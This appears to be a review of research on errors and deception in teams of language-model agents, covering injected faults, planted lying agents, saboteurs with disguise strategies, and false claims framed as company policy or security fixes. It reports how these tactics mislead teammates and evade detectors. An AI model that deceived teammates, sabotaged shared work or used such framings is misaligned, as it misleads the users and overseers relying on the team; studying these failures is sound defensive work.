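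The GPT-3.5 difference is too small to support any conclusion. Those figures average over the three team structures. Averaging over the four tasks instead reverses the order for GPT-3.5 (9.07 points for AutoInject and 9.42 for AutoTransform), but the larger difference with GPT-4o remains (8.59 and 15.49). In a test with LLaMA-3.1-70B, AutoTransform did more harm than AutoInject in linear teams (61.9 points against 35.1) but less in hierarchical ones (9.2 against 20.5).

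A more basic problem is that nobody matched the error rates. Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to ask a GPT-3.5 agent for syntax errors in 20% of its lines, but the agent put them in 1.56% on average. When they asked for 40%, they got 9.49%, with individual outputs ranging from none to 90%. These figures do not give the error rate in the main experiments, where the agents chose their own subtle errors. A single GPT-3.5 agent under AutoTransform solved only 3.9% of the coding problems, so it must have spoiled nearly every function it could otherwise have written correctly.

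That result also shows how much the teammates' response matters. Without teammates, GPT-3.5 did worse on code under AutoTransform than under AutoInject (3.9% against 15.2%), but in teams it did better under AutoTransform (44.9% against 39.1%). This is probably because a transformed agent can accept a correction, while AutoInject at its default setting corrupts each new attempt.

The two methods' errors also differed in content and in which model wrote them. When a Camel team built a Snake game, the program ran under AutoTransform, but the left arrow moved the snake up, while under AutoInject the program would not start. In the GPT-4o teams, GPT-3.5 still wrote the errors that AutoInject inserted, but agents altered by AutoTransform used GPT-4o to write their own. AutoTransform may therefore have done more damage because a more capable model wrote its errors.

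The design in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) would control the amount of corruption more closely. In a coordination game, a program reverses the actions of randomly chosen agents after they have decided, and the same model writes a plausible justification for each reversed action. The agents do not intend to mislead anyone, but their teammates receive a false report with an argument to support it.

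### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues also tested two ways of repairing the damage. The Challenger is an extra instruction that makes each agent check incoming messages for deliberate errors before it does its own task. The Inspector is an additional agent that reads every message and rewrites those it considers faulty. In the Self-collaboration team, with GPT-3.5 and the coding problems, the percentages solved were:

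| | No errors | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Together, the Challenger and the Inspector recovered 96.4% of the loss under AutoTransform and 93.2% under AutoInject, and they barely reduced performance when there were no errors. The agents could evidently find most of the mistakes but did not do so until asked. However, the Challenger's prompt states that a "vicious agent" is present, and the Inspector's warns that there may be such agents. Teammates in the other experiments had no such warning, so it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from checking messages and how much from being told to suspect them.

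### An error in one agent's input or in everyone's

AutoInject starts with an error in one agent's output. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an error in one agent's input (localized exposure) with the same error in an input that several agents share (common exposure). The researchers used questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and built six kinds of team with each of three Qwen models. A language model created the factual errors by changing a name, relation, date or quantity in the text and nothing else.

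Common exposure lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when averaged over the six kinds of team. Localized exposure lowered it by about 2 to 4 points, and was less harmful than common exposure in every combination of model and team. The loss varied widely between teams. With a 14-billion-parameter model, common exposure reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in a team whose members all exchanged messages, but from 34% to 28% in a team that revised its work through feedback. The largest model was the most accurate without injected errors but lost 21 to 33 points under common exposure.

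Giving several agents the same error matches the trap questions in the theory of voting, where shared evidence misleads several agents at once. But it also changes two things together, because more agents read the error and fewer read the correct text. Giving the error to all agents except one would help show whether a single correct source is enough to repair it.

Yu and colleagues also built a mathematical model, REPA, of how a change in one message affects later ones. They run each task with and without the error and have another language model score, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From these scores they estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change, then combine the estimates along the routes that messages take.

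A simplified example shows why an error has a larger effect when all agents are exposed to it. Suppose three agents work in a chain. The first reads only a source text, and each later agent takes half of its input from the source and half from the previous agent's message. Each agent passes on 60% of any change in its input. If only the first agent's copy of the source contains an error of size 1, the first agent's output changes by 0.6, the second's by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the third's by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.054. If all three copies contain the error, the second agent's output changes by 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.48 and the third's by 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.24) = 0.444, about eight times the third agent's change in the first case.

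REPA is quite accurate at ranking conditions by how far changes spread. Its average rank correlation is 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicts the final change directly from the first one. REPA is only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It predicts changes in content rather than wrong answers, so it does not directly relate an error rate to accuracy.

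### Fifteen kinds of fault

Jia and colleagues varied the kind of fault instead of its rate. They tested MetaGPT on code, Camel on a simulated web shop and Table-Critic, a team that repeatedly criticises and revises its answers, on questions about tables. Each team ran once with GPT-5 and once with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. The robustness score is the share of the tasks a team solves without faults that it still solves with them:

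| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | above 93% | not tested |
| Unworkable plan | 44% (DeepSeek-V3), 56% (GPT-5) | above 89% |
| Plausible false statements | 23% (DeepSeek-V3), 45% (GPT-5) | not tested |
| Contradictory or vague user request | at most 14% | 17% to 41% |
| Order to trust a teammate completely | 0% (both models) | 71% (DeepSeek-V3), 6% (GPT-5) |

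MetaGPT withstands routing faults because its software filters out repeated and irrelevant messages. These filters can't catch a plausible false statement, so the agents have to recognise it themselves. GPT-5 did this better because it compared what it received with the original task. But when the agents had orders to trust incorrect information from a teammate, GPT-5 did worse. Table-Critic collapsed with GPT-5, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the model's stricter obedience. A more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable to a false instruction even though it is better at detecting false content.

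A bad user request resembles common exposure because every agent starts from it. The low scores exaggerate the teams' weakness, though. In one example, the user asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100 and also limits the discount to $5. No program can satisfy both conditions, so even an ideal team could only ask the user what they meant.

Jia and colleagues also measure whether agents fix an error separately from whether they finish the task. When they altered tool calls, for instance by breaking their format or choosing the wrong tool, the teams responded in at least 85% of cases. Every response corrected the immediate fault, yet in some settings the team completed little more than 61% of these tasks. For false statements, the response rate was 100% in every system tested, even though MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3 kept only 23% of its successes. A response therefore does not mean that an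 agent identified the falsehood. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) notes that these experiments do not control how long a fault lasts, so they cannot show whether a recurring error does more harm than a single one.

### How far one false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false claim through six agent frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then measured the adoption rate, here the share of agents that stated the claim or relied on it. The rate reached 100% in five frameworks and averaged 89.2% in the sixth, LangChain, even though several of the teams included a reviewer.

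Xie and colleagues present this as a test of how teams amplify ordinary mistakes, but they put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which language models are trained to follow. In a second experiment, they sent a false claim as a normal message and counted how often it corrupted the team's final product. Stated plainly, the claim did so in at most 11.7% of runs, except in MetaGPT on mathematical problems, where it did so in 46.7%. In every framework but CrewAI, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs when presented as company policy and in 77% to 100% when presented as an urgent security fix. In CrewAI, the two methods succeeded in 32% to 52% of runs. Each run contained one false message, so the increase came from its wording and not from a higher error rate.

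To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues use a model from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, β the probability that one message persuades its reader, and δ the probability that an agent drops the claim. Then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. If β is 0.4 and two such agents hold the claim, a reader that does not yet hold it takes it up with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, because it has to resist both. When few agents hold the claim, the model predicts growth if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a number that measures how strongly messages can build on one another as they circulate. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4.

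This threshold fails for chains. In a one-way chain no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the threshold never predicts growth. Yet 92% of the agents in a five-agent chain ended up with the item that Xie and colleagues used to fit their model. That item was a meaningless codeword, which agents have no reason to reject, and the estimates of δ were at or near zero. The fit therefore shows how readily agents copy text, but little about whether they would correct a false claim.

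An experiment in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) also supports the idea that exposure drives the spread. Each agent that read an error was about equally likely to adopt it however many links the network had, but with more links, more agents read the error. Total adoption rose when the number of links per agent went from two to four, then levelled off.

Counting how often agents adopt an error requires care, because an agent may mention an error in order to reject it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automatic judge that treated agents as believing a teammate's error when they had only reported it. Xie and colleagues exclude mentions that an agent explicitly rejects. Their evidence that late corrections are harder is weaker. They count the rounds containing the error before someone intervenes,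 which rise from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 at step 6. This count grows with delay almost by definition, and it does not show whether the later correction worked.

They also tested software that splits each message into separate claims, checks them against confirmed claims and outside evidence, and sends false ones back to the agent for revision. It kept the final product free of the planted claim in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strictly it checked, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. When the software checked claims but did not block the false ones, the final product was free of the planted claim in 3.1% of runs.

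## Experiments that plant a lying agent

AutoTransform prompts an agent to make subtle mistakes of its own choosing. Other experimenters assign the lying agent one falsehood to defend, so they can tell whether its teammates adopt that falsehood or just fail to find the right answer.

### A debater with a wrong answer

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024). Three copies of one model answered a multiple-choice question, read each other's answers, revised their own twice and took a majority vote. The researchers gave one copy a wrong answer, told it to persuade the others that the answer was right, and reminded it in each round not to change it. The lying copy lowered the team's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%, depending on the model and the subject.

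Some of that loss would occur even if the liar persuaded no one. In a vote among three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time, replacing one with an agent that is always wrong lowers accuracy from 89.6% to 64%, since both of the others must then be right. Amayuelas and colleagues also compared the votes at the start and end of the debate, which shows the effect of the discussion. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 teams fell another 20 to 30 points during the debate, and their honest members increasingly sided with the liar. The change for GPT-4o teams ranged from a 6-point loss to a 9-point gain, and their honest members agreed with the liar less by the end. Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds did not help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. A warning about a possible adversary helped most models but not all.

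Newer experiments also vary which model plays the liar. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) gave hard mathematics problems to teams of three Llama-3.1-70B agents, then replaced one member with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The honest members' final accuracy was 42% in the original team, 71% when the replacement was honest and 22% when it was told to defend a wrong answer. Accuracy with the lying replacement was therefore 49 points lower than with the honest one, but only 20 points lower than in the original team.

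In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026), Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues compared nine combinations of models and mathematics tests. When the liar's model was better at the test than its teammates' model, the first exchange turned right answers into wrong ones 10.16 percentage points more often than in a team of honest copies, compared with 0.36 points more often when the liar's model was worse. A weaker liar can still do harm over several rounds. On questions that require several facts, one lowered its teammates' accuracy by 4.5 points by the fourth round of revision, compared with 9.5 points for a liar that ran on the same model as its teammates. Stronger models may also follow the order to stay wrong more often. In one comparison, gpt-oss-120b followed it in 99.75% of cases and Gemma-3-12B in 68.54%.

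In these mathematics debates, correct answers spread more easily than false ones. A Qwen-7B agent that began with a wrong answer switched to the right one about 60% of the time when an honest gpt-oss-120b agent had the correct answer. A Qwen-7B agent that began with the right answer gave it up only 6% of the time when gpt-oss-120b was lying. The two figures come from different questions, since agents tend to start out right on the easier ones. Agents can also check mathematical arguments, which is not possible for every kind of claim.

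An honest expert can also protect a team that contains a liar. In a team of two honest Llama agents and a lying one, at least one honest agent abandoned a right answer on 31% of the problems that both honest agents had initially solved. Replacing one of the honest agents with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model, reduced this to 6%. The drop overstates the protection, because the stronger model was one of the two agents being measured.

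### A saboteur in three kinds of team

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hid one saboteur at a random position in teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. The saboteur had to sound cooperative while either arguing for a poor but defensible solution, shifting the group towards a different question, presenting false information as accepted fact, or prolonging the discussion.

The teams had three structures. In the decentralized one, agents discuss as equals and vote. In the centralized one, a coordinator hands out the work and a validator checks the results. In the layered one, an analyst divides the task among specialists, and a validator combines their answers. These are the percentages of tasks solved without a saboteur and with one that introduced false information, from 100 questions per test:

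| Task | Decentralized | Centralized | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | 84 → 55 | 72 → 61 | 76 → 66 |
| Biographies | 70 → 45 | 63 → 52 | 64 → 53 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96 → 67 | 93 → 84 | 94 → 73 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85 → 76 | 76 → 70 | 84 → 76 |

The decentralized teams lost the most on all four tests. Xie and colleagues suggest that a falsehood spreads freely when no agent is assigned to check the discussion. The table shows that layered teams, which they describe as robust, still lost 21 points on school mathematics, and shifting the question lowered the same score by 25. The validator at the end evidently missed some of the mistakes that reached it.

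Prolonging the discussion changed accuracy by at most seven points in the decentralized teams, but it increased the amount of text they processed by 45% to 68%. The user pays for the extra text, a harm that accuracy scores alone would not show.

Disguise also made the saboteur harder to find. Xie and colleagues built a detector that profiles each agent's personality from its messages and questions agents whose behaviour changes. They measured it by F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and penalizes both missed saboteurs and false alarms. In centralized teams, the detector scored between 67 and 78 against the four disguised strategies and above 89 against two undisguised ones, including stating invented facts outright.

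When the saboteur tried to shift the question, decentralized teams solved 56% of the coding problems with three members but only 31% with six. In a discussion, each additional member may read the mistake and repeat it, whereas adding members to a simple vote should make it safer, because one bad vote counts for less. Larger teams may also work together less well even without a saboteur.

### Agreement on a number

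In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found that language-model agents struggle to agree even when nothing is at stake. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer it to any other. In every round, each agent announces a number and a justification to everyone, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents end with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

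Without any Byzantine agents, groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It also fell with group size, from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning possible traitors in the instructions lowered the success rate of Qwen3-14B groups from 75.4% to 59.1%, although all the agents were honest.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. They report that adding just one made the success rate collapse. They found that many groups ran out of time without agreeing, while the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid result.

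In classical theory, nine members can tolerate one Byzantine fault, and this game is easier than the generals' problem because a traitor has to send everyone the same message. The eight honest agents also had more than the six votes needed to stop. The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but these agents had to improvise one in conversation. A fixed rule, such as adopting the lowest-numbered agent's first proposal, would have produced an agreement in one round if that agent was honest.

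The Byzantine agents also had an easier task than most planted liars. Their instructions counted a timeout as a win, so they only had to cause confusion, and they had no truth to conceal because no number was correct. The experiment shows how easily one member can disrupt an agreement, but it does not test whether honest agents come to believe a falsehood.

### Five witnesses and a turnip

The object-location stories of Yan and colleagues do test this, and the agents cannot find the answer by calculation. Each of the 120 stories describes three, four or five moves of an object. Five agents, all running on the same model, each see only some of the moves. No agent can work out the final location alone, but the four agents other than the key witness always have enough information between them. The key witness lies in one version of the experiment.

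One story follows a turnip that starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it from there to a green bottle, and Lucas puts it back in the pantry. The agents see the following:

| Agent | What the agent saw | Last known location |
|---|---|---|
| Amelia | Her own move, pantry to box | Blue box |
| Ella | The start and Amelia's move | Blue box |
| Mason | The start and, after a gap, Hannah's move | Green bottle |
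| Hannah | Her own move and Lucas's move | Green pantry |
| Lucas | His own move, bottle to pantry | Green pantry |

The agents have no common clock, so they have to work out the order of the moves from where each one starts and ends. Amelia's move ends at the box, where Hannah's begins, and Hannah's ends at the bottle, where Lucas's begins. The turnip must therefore be in the pantry. The agents can conclude this without Hannah's testimony, because Mason saw her move and Lucas knows his own.

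In the lying version, Hannah describes both moves accurately and then adds that the turnip went back to the green bottle. Lucas cannot refute this, because he doesn't know what happened after his own move. Mason truthfully reports that he last saw the turnip in the bottle, which seems to support Hannah even though he is describing an earlier moment. The turnip is in the bottle if all five agents are telling the truth, and in the pantry only if Hannah's last claim is false.

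The agents know that at most one participant may be unreliable, but not which one. Yan and colleagues checked that exactly two accounts fit the evidence in every version with a liar, one ending at the true location and the other at the liar's, so even a perfect reasoner could not be certain which is right. Agents are instructed to answer UNKNOWN when the evidence permits more than one location, which makes UNKNOWN the most defensible vote. The design should therefore produce a low rate of correct answers. A majority for the liar's location is a clearer failure, because the team has settled on one account when it should have stayed undecided.

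### Results with a lying witness

Each agent first gives a private judgment based only on what it saw. All five then post testimony on a shared board and give a second judgment. Three rounds of public discussion follow, each with another private vote. A majority means that at least three of the four other agents agree, and the key witness's vote never counts. Yan and colleagues ran every story once with an honest witness and once with a lying one, using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, which makes 360 runs of each version:

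| Final result | Honest witness | Lying witness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the liar's location | 4.44% | 43.33% |
| No consensus | 22.50% | 42.22% |
| Majority for another location | 0.56% | 0.28% |

With a liar, the share of correct majorities fell by 58 points. About two thirds of that drop became majorities for the liar's location, and one third became undecided teams. All three models did significantly worse with a liar. Grok-4.5 had the highest share of correct majorities with an honest witness and the lowest with a lying one, a drop of 79.17 points, so its skill at combining honest reports did not protect it. However, its teams were more often undecided, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's teams mostly erred by choosing the liar's location. Since the evidence did not settle the question, Grok-4.5's indecision was a better response than its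 score suggests.

Most of the damage occurred before any discussion. As soon as the agents had read the testimony, 61.7% of teams with an honest witness had a correct majority, compared with 12.2% of teams with a liar. Discussion then raised the share by 10.8 percentage points for teams with an honest witness, but by only 1.9 points for teams with a liar. It mainly moved teams with a liar from uncertainty to the wrong answer, as majorities for the false location rose from 27.5% to 43.3%. This happened even though the agents had explicit instructions to check the order of events and the independence of sources in the second round, and to preserve any remaining uncertainty in the third.

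### A silent witness and a false one

A lying witness deprives the team of a true report, gives it a false one and keeps arguing for the false one. Yan and colleagues separated these effects by running the same 120 stories again with GPT-5.5. This time the key witness posted its testimony and then left, taking no part in the discussion or the final vote. The testimony was true in one version and false in another. In a third, it was a placeholder with no information about the object, so the witness was in effect silent.

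When the witness was silent, 93 of the 120 teams (77.5%) reached a correct majority. Results were broadly similar when the witness testified truthfully and left, and when it stayed and was honest. The other four agents had enough evidence, as the design intended, and could usually combine it. The missing report from the key witness therefore explains little of the harm that a liar does.

When the witness gave false testimony and left, correct majorities fell to 37 of 120, 46.67 percentage points lower than when it stayed silent. The two versions differed only in what the witness posted before leaving. In both, the same four other agents had seen the same moves and had three rounds to discuss them.

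In the five-voter example, members that were always wrong also did more damage than silent ones, but they did it by voting. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the key witness cannot vote, so the whole loss of 46.67 points comes from what the other agents read. A more robust voting rule could not have prevented the loss, because most honest agents were no longer voting for the right answer.

The turnip story shows how a single report can do this. If Hannah says nothing, the other reports form one chain that ends at the pantry. Her false report adds a link to that chain without removing any, so the right answer is no longer the only one that fits. An agent looking for contradictions will find none, because the false report agrees with everything the honest witnesses saw.

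The results for the three kinds of lie support this explanation. The invented extra move was the most disruptive. In the second kind, the witness adds no move but claims to have watched for longer than it did and to have seen the object at its old location at the end. No reported move takes the object back there, and the agents have instructions not to invent one. Teams that heard this lie mostly ended undecided. In the third kind, the liar presents an old message from another agent as recent news. Teams recovered from this lie most often, perhaps because a second-hand report is weaker evidence than a sighting. The three lies ranked in the same order of disruption whether the liar left or stayed.

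A liar that stayed for the whole discussion did little more damage to the final result than one that left, so its continued arguing seems to have mattered much less than its first statement. However, references to the false testimony multiplied only when the liar stayed. By the second round, almost no agent in those teams still relied on the true testimony alone, while a substantial number did in the teams that the liar had left.

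Yan and colleagues conclude that honest agents sustain a falsehood after the deceiver has left. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because the testimony board is part of every agent's prompt in every round. The honest agents repeated the false report to each other, but they could also reread the original each round, even after its author left. Removing the report from the board after the first vote would show whether repetition by honest agents is enough to sustain the falsehood.

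### How agents adopted and relayed the testimony

To follow the two accounts through the discussion, Yan and colleagues looked at the three agents that had not seen the last move. In the turnip story, these are Amelia, Ella and Mason, who had to rely on Hannah and Lucas for the ending. A statement by one of the three counts as referring to a testimony if it cites that testimony, directly or through an earlier message. It counts as adopting the testimony if it also endorses the location that the testimony supports.

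When the key witness lied throughout, these agents referred to the true and false testimonies about equally often, but they adopted the false one in 70.7% of their statements and the true one in 25.4%. They had therefore received the true testimony, and their error was in what they concluded from it.

The two adoption rates measure which conclusion the agents reached, not which witness they trusted, so the rate for the true testimony understates their trust in the honest witness. In the turnip story, Hannah confirms Lucas's move and then adds another. An agent that believes everything Lucas says can still conclude that the turnip is in the bottle, and its statement then counts as adopting Hannah's testimony and not his.

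The false account also passed through more intermediaries. Yan and colleagues assign order 1 to a statement that cites the original testimony, order 2 to one that cites such a statement, and so on. If Amelia cites Hannah's testimony, Ella cites Amelia and Mason cites Ella, Mason's statement has order 3. Among agents that relied on only one of the two accounts, the average order in the last round was 2.66 for the false account and 1.33 for the true one. A long chain can look like agreement among several sources, even though all of its statements trace back to one witness.

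Of the agents that cited only the true testimony in the first round, 82.87% were also using the false testimony by the second. Only 38.31% of those that began with the false testimony had added the true one by then. By the last round, 57.6% of all agents were using both, but fewer than 45% of these voted for the true location. Hearing both sides is therefore not enough for agents to choose the right location when nothing in the evidence shows which side is wrong.

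Honest agents continued to relay the false testimony after the liar left. In the last round of the GPT-5.5 experiment, Yan and colleagues counted 273 cases in which an honest agent referred to the testimony, and in 197 of them the agent adopted it. These were honest mistakes about a claim the agents had no way to disprove.

### Observers without evidence of their own

Yan and colleagues also added three observers to the teams with a lying witness. The observers had seen none of the moves and could read only the testimony board and the public discussion. In one version, they just read the finished discussion and then voted. They reached a correct majority in 32 runs, and the participants did so in 31. But the observers reached a majority for the liar's location in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. The observers were more cautious even though they needed only two of three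 votes for a majority, while the participants needed three of four.

In the other version, the observers added their own statements in each round. Majorities for the liar's location fell by 90% overall, but majorities for the true location also fell. The observers cited both testimonies about as often as the participants did and rarely adopted either. In the second round, they tended to cite the original testimony rather than the participants' interpretations of it.

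Yan and colleagues describe the observers as "cautious but not corrective". This is to be expected, because the observers read a record that supported two accounts and had no other evidence for deciding between them. Correction would have required new evidence, such as a report from a witness who was still watching when the turnip supposedly returned to the bottle.

Part of the effect is arithmetic. A majority of the enlarged group of seven needs four votes. If all three observers vote UNKNOWN, the four participants have to be unanimous, whereas three of them were enough before. Adding uncommitted voters therefore makes any majority harder to reach, including a correct one. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, as it might be in a medical diagnosis, but not if the team has to act either way.

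### Limits of a scripted lie

In these stories, the experimenters choose the false location and give the lying agent a fixed list of false claims. The agent may only reword these claims and combine them with public evidence. When it writes its public statements, its prompt does not include what it saw. An agent that improvised its lies might contradict itself and be easier to catch, or adapt to objections and be harder to catch.

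Yan and colleagues also kept only stories in which the lie fits the rest of the evidence. In every story, one or two honest agents had last seen the object at the location the liar names. The results therefore show what a lie that fits the evidence can do, but not how often a liar would find one in an ordinary task. The models also ran only once on each version of a story, with little or no reasoning effort. With more time to reason, they might have noticed more often that two accounts were possible.

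No version of the experiment includes a witness that gives the same false testimony by honest mistake. This omission matters little when the witness leaves, because its teammates would read the same testimony from a liar and from an agent with a false memory. The loss of 46.67 points therefore measures the effect of the message, not of the intent behind it. The omission matters more when the witness stays, because an honest agent might withdraw its claim once Lucas objected, while the planted liar is instructed not to. Becker and colleagues' honest agents, which read false passages, are closer to a mistaken witness, but they work on different tasks.

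Yan and colleagues also did not test a random error. If Hannah had misremembered her own move and said she had put the turnip in a red crate, two witnesses would have contradicted her, because Mason saw her put it in the bottle and Lucas picked it up from there. The other reports would still have led to the pantry. This mistake would probably have done much less harm than the invented return to the bottle, even though each is one false statement by the same agent.

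## False, irrelevant and empty information given to honest agents

Becker and colleagues studied teams with no deceptive agents. They varied the content of a short passage that some agents read before answering, and the number of agents that read it. Intent to deceive therefore cannot explain any difference in accuracy.

Each team consisted of copies of one model, either Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. All three are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and much less capable than the strongest current systems.

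### The passages and the five conditions

The questions come from three existing tests. Those in Complex Web Questions are about facts that take several steps to find. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In ETHICS, the agent reads a short scenario and decides whether most people would call it ethical or unethical.

For each of 1,142 questions, Llama-3.3 wrote a plain false statement meant to lead a reader to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, clickbait, propaganda and satire. The resulting collection of 10,278 passages is called MINT. A single agent answered each question without any passage and then with each of five kinds. This table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, as a range over the three models:

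| Passage | Content | Complex Web Questions | ETHICS | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant false | The plain false statement | −12 to −16 | −27 to −43 | −17 to −29 |
| Relevant true | A statement that supports the right answer | +18 to +20 | 0 to +5 | +3 to +12 |
| Irrelevant false | A false passage for another question | at most 6 either way | −19 for GLM-4.7, otherwise at most 6 either way | at most 6 either way |
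| Irrelevant true | Text from Wikipedia on another topic | −5 to +1 | −6 to +4 | −3 to +1 |
| Filler | Sentences with no particular topic | −5 to 0 | −5 to +3 | −3 to +3 |

A relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points. The three kinds of irrelevant or empty passage changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that GLM-4.7 lost 19 points on ETHICS after reading a false passage about a different scenario, perhaps because a claim that one act is acceptable can affect how a model judges another. The filler and the Wikipedia text were longer than the plain false statements, so extra length does not explain the drop in accuracy.

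Relevant true passages raised accuracy, by almost 20 points on the factual questions. Agents evidently use relevant information whether it is true or false, and have trouble telling the difference.

### Style and the choice of writer

A statement's style affected errors less than whether it was true. Becker and colleagues found that, compared with the plain false statement, the eight styles multiplied the odds of an error (the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one) by between 0.67 for clickbait and 1.28 for hoax. If the plain statement made an agent wrong 40% of the time, the clickbait version would make it wrong 31% of the time and the hoax version 46%.

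Some of that gap probably comes from differences in the passages' content. Two language models acting as judges checked whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one. On Complex Web Questions, 39% of the hoax passages did both, compared with 22% of the clickbait passages.

Wording mattered much more in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, where a false claim rarely succeeded when stated plainly but usually succeeded when presented as company policy. MINT's styles may matter less because they imitate kinds of publication and claim no authority over the agent.

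Which model wrote the falsehood made a larger difference. On WinoGrande, false statements by GPT-OSS reduced each of the three models' accuracy by about twice as much as those by Llama-3.3. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell 50 points when it read its own false statements and 24 when it read Llama-3.3's. This supports the suspicion that AutoTransform did more damage than AutoInject in GPT-4o teams partly because a more capable model wrote its errors.

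### Relevance in comparisons of random and targeted errors

A targeted falsehood is relevant by design, while a random error may alter something the answer does not depend on. Suppose a relevant error lowers accuracy by 30 points and an irrelevant one by 2. If one random error in four is relevant, the average loss is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 2 = 9 points. Targeted falsehoods would then look more than three times as harmful as random errors, even if they were no more persuasive than the relevant ones. A fair comparison therefore needs targeted falsehoods and random errors that are equally relevant and equally frequent.

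Llama-3.3 wrote each of the irrelevant false passages to mislead, but they did little harm when attached to a different question.

None of the five conditions contains an error that is relevant to the question but favours no particular wrong answer. The passages that failed the judges' check come closest. In one example, the question is which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). The false statement is that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam that leads tourists to confuse the codes. This hints at Laos, which has code 856, but doesn't claim that Laos has code 855.

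The judges confirmed the plain false statement for 98 of the Complex Web Questions, 114 of the ETHICS questions and 183 of the WinoGrande questions, between a quarter and a half of each set. For WinoGrande, a passage only had to support the wrong answer, because the scenarios are fictional and leave little to contradict. On the two tests with two options, confirmed statements lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the others did. With GPT-OSS on ETHICS, confirmed statements lowered accuracy by 69 points and the others by 16. A false statement on the right topic therefore does much less harm if it doesn't clearly support a wrong answer.

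The debate experiments use only the confirmed statements, which are the most effective passages, so they overstate the harm from an average one. Two of the three models in the debates were also the judges that helped select the passages. However, the models ranked in the same order of vulnerability when Becker and colleagues relied only on a judge other than the model being tested.

### Dilution in a vote

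A team with one misinformed member can look robust just because its other members outvote that one. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time without the passage and 30% of the time with it. Three agents answer independently and take a majority vote, and one of them has read the passage. The team is right if both of the others are right, or if one of them and the misinformed agent are:

0.9² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.864

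A single agent's score falls by 60 points when it reads the passage, but the team's score falls only from 97.2% to 86.4%, even though no agent notices or corrects anything. This effect is called dilution.

To separate dilution from the effect of conversation, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a matched vote, in which the same number of members were misinformed but the members never talked to each other. They drew three separate answers from the same model, included the passage in as many prompts as in the debate, and took the majority answer. If all three answers differed, they used the first.

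The next table compares the example with GLM-4.7's results on ETHICS, as percentages of questions answered correctly. The debating agents also decided by vote:

| Misinformed members | Example | Matched vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| One | 86.4 | 85.1 | 77.8 |
| Two | 46.8 | 38.6 | 59.6 |
| Three | 21.6 | 20.2 | 44.2 |

The real vote without misinformation was less accurate than the example because answers from the same model tend to share mistakes. With one misinformed member, the debate was right on 77.8% of questions, while a single GLM-4.7 agent that had read the passage was right on at most 23%. The matched vote did 7.3 points better than the debate, so the debate's advantage over the single agent doesn't show that debating protects the team.

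### When debate helps and when it hurts

The same pattern appears in most combinations of model and test. These are the differences between debate and the matched vote in percentage points, where a positive number means that debate was more accurate:

| Model and test | One misinformed | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3, Complex Web Questions | −3.7 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
| Llama-3.3, ETHICS | −7.0 | +21.1 | +11.1 |
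| Llama-3.3, WinoGrande | −8.2 | −7.1 | −6.9 |
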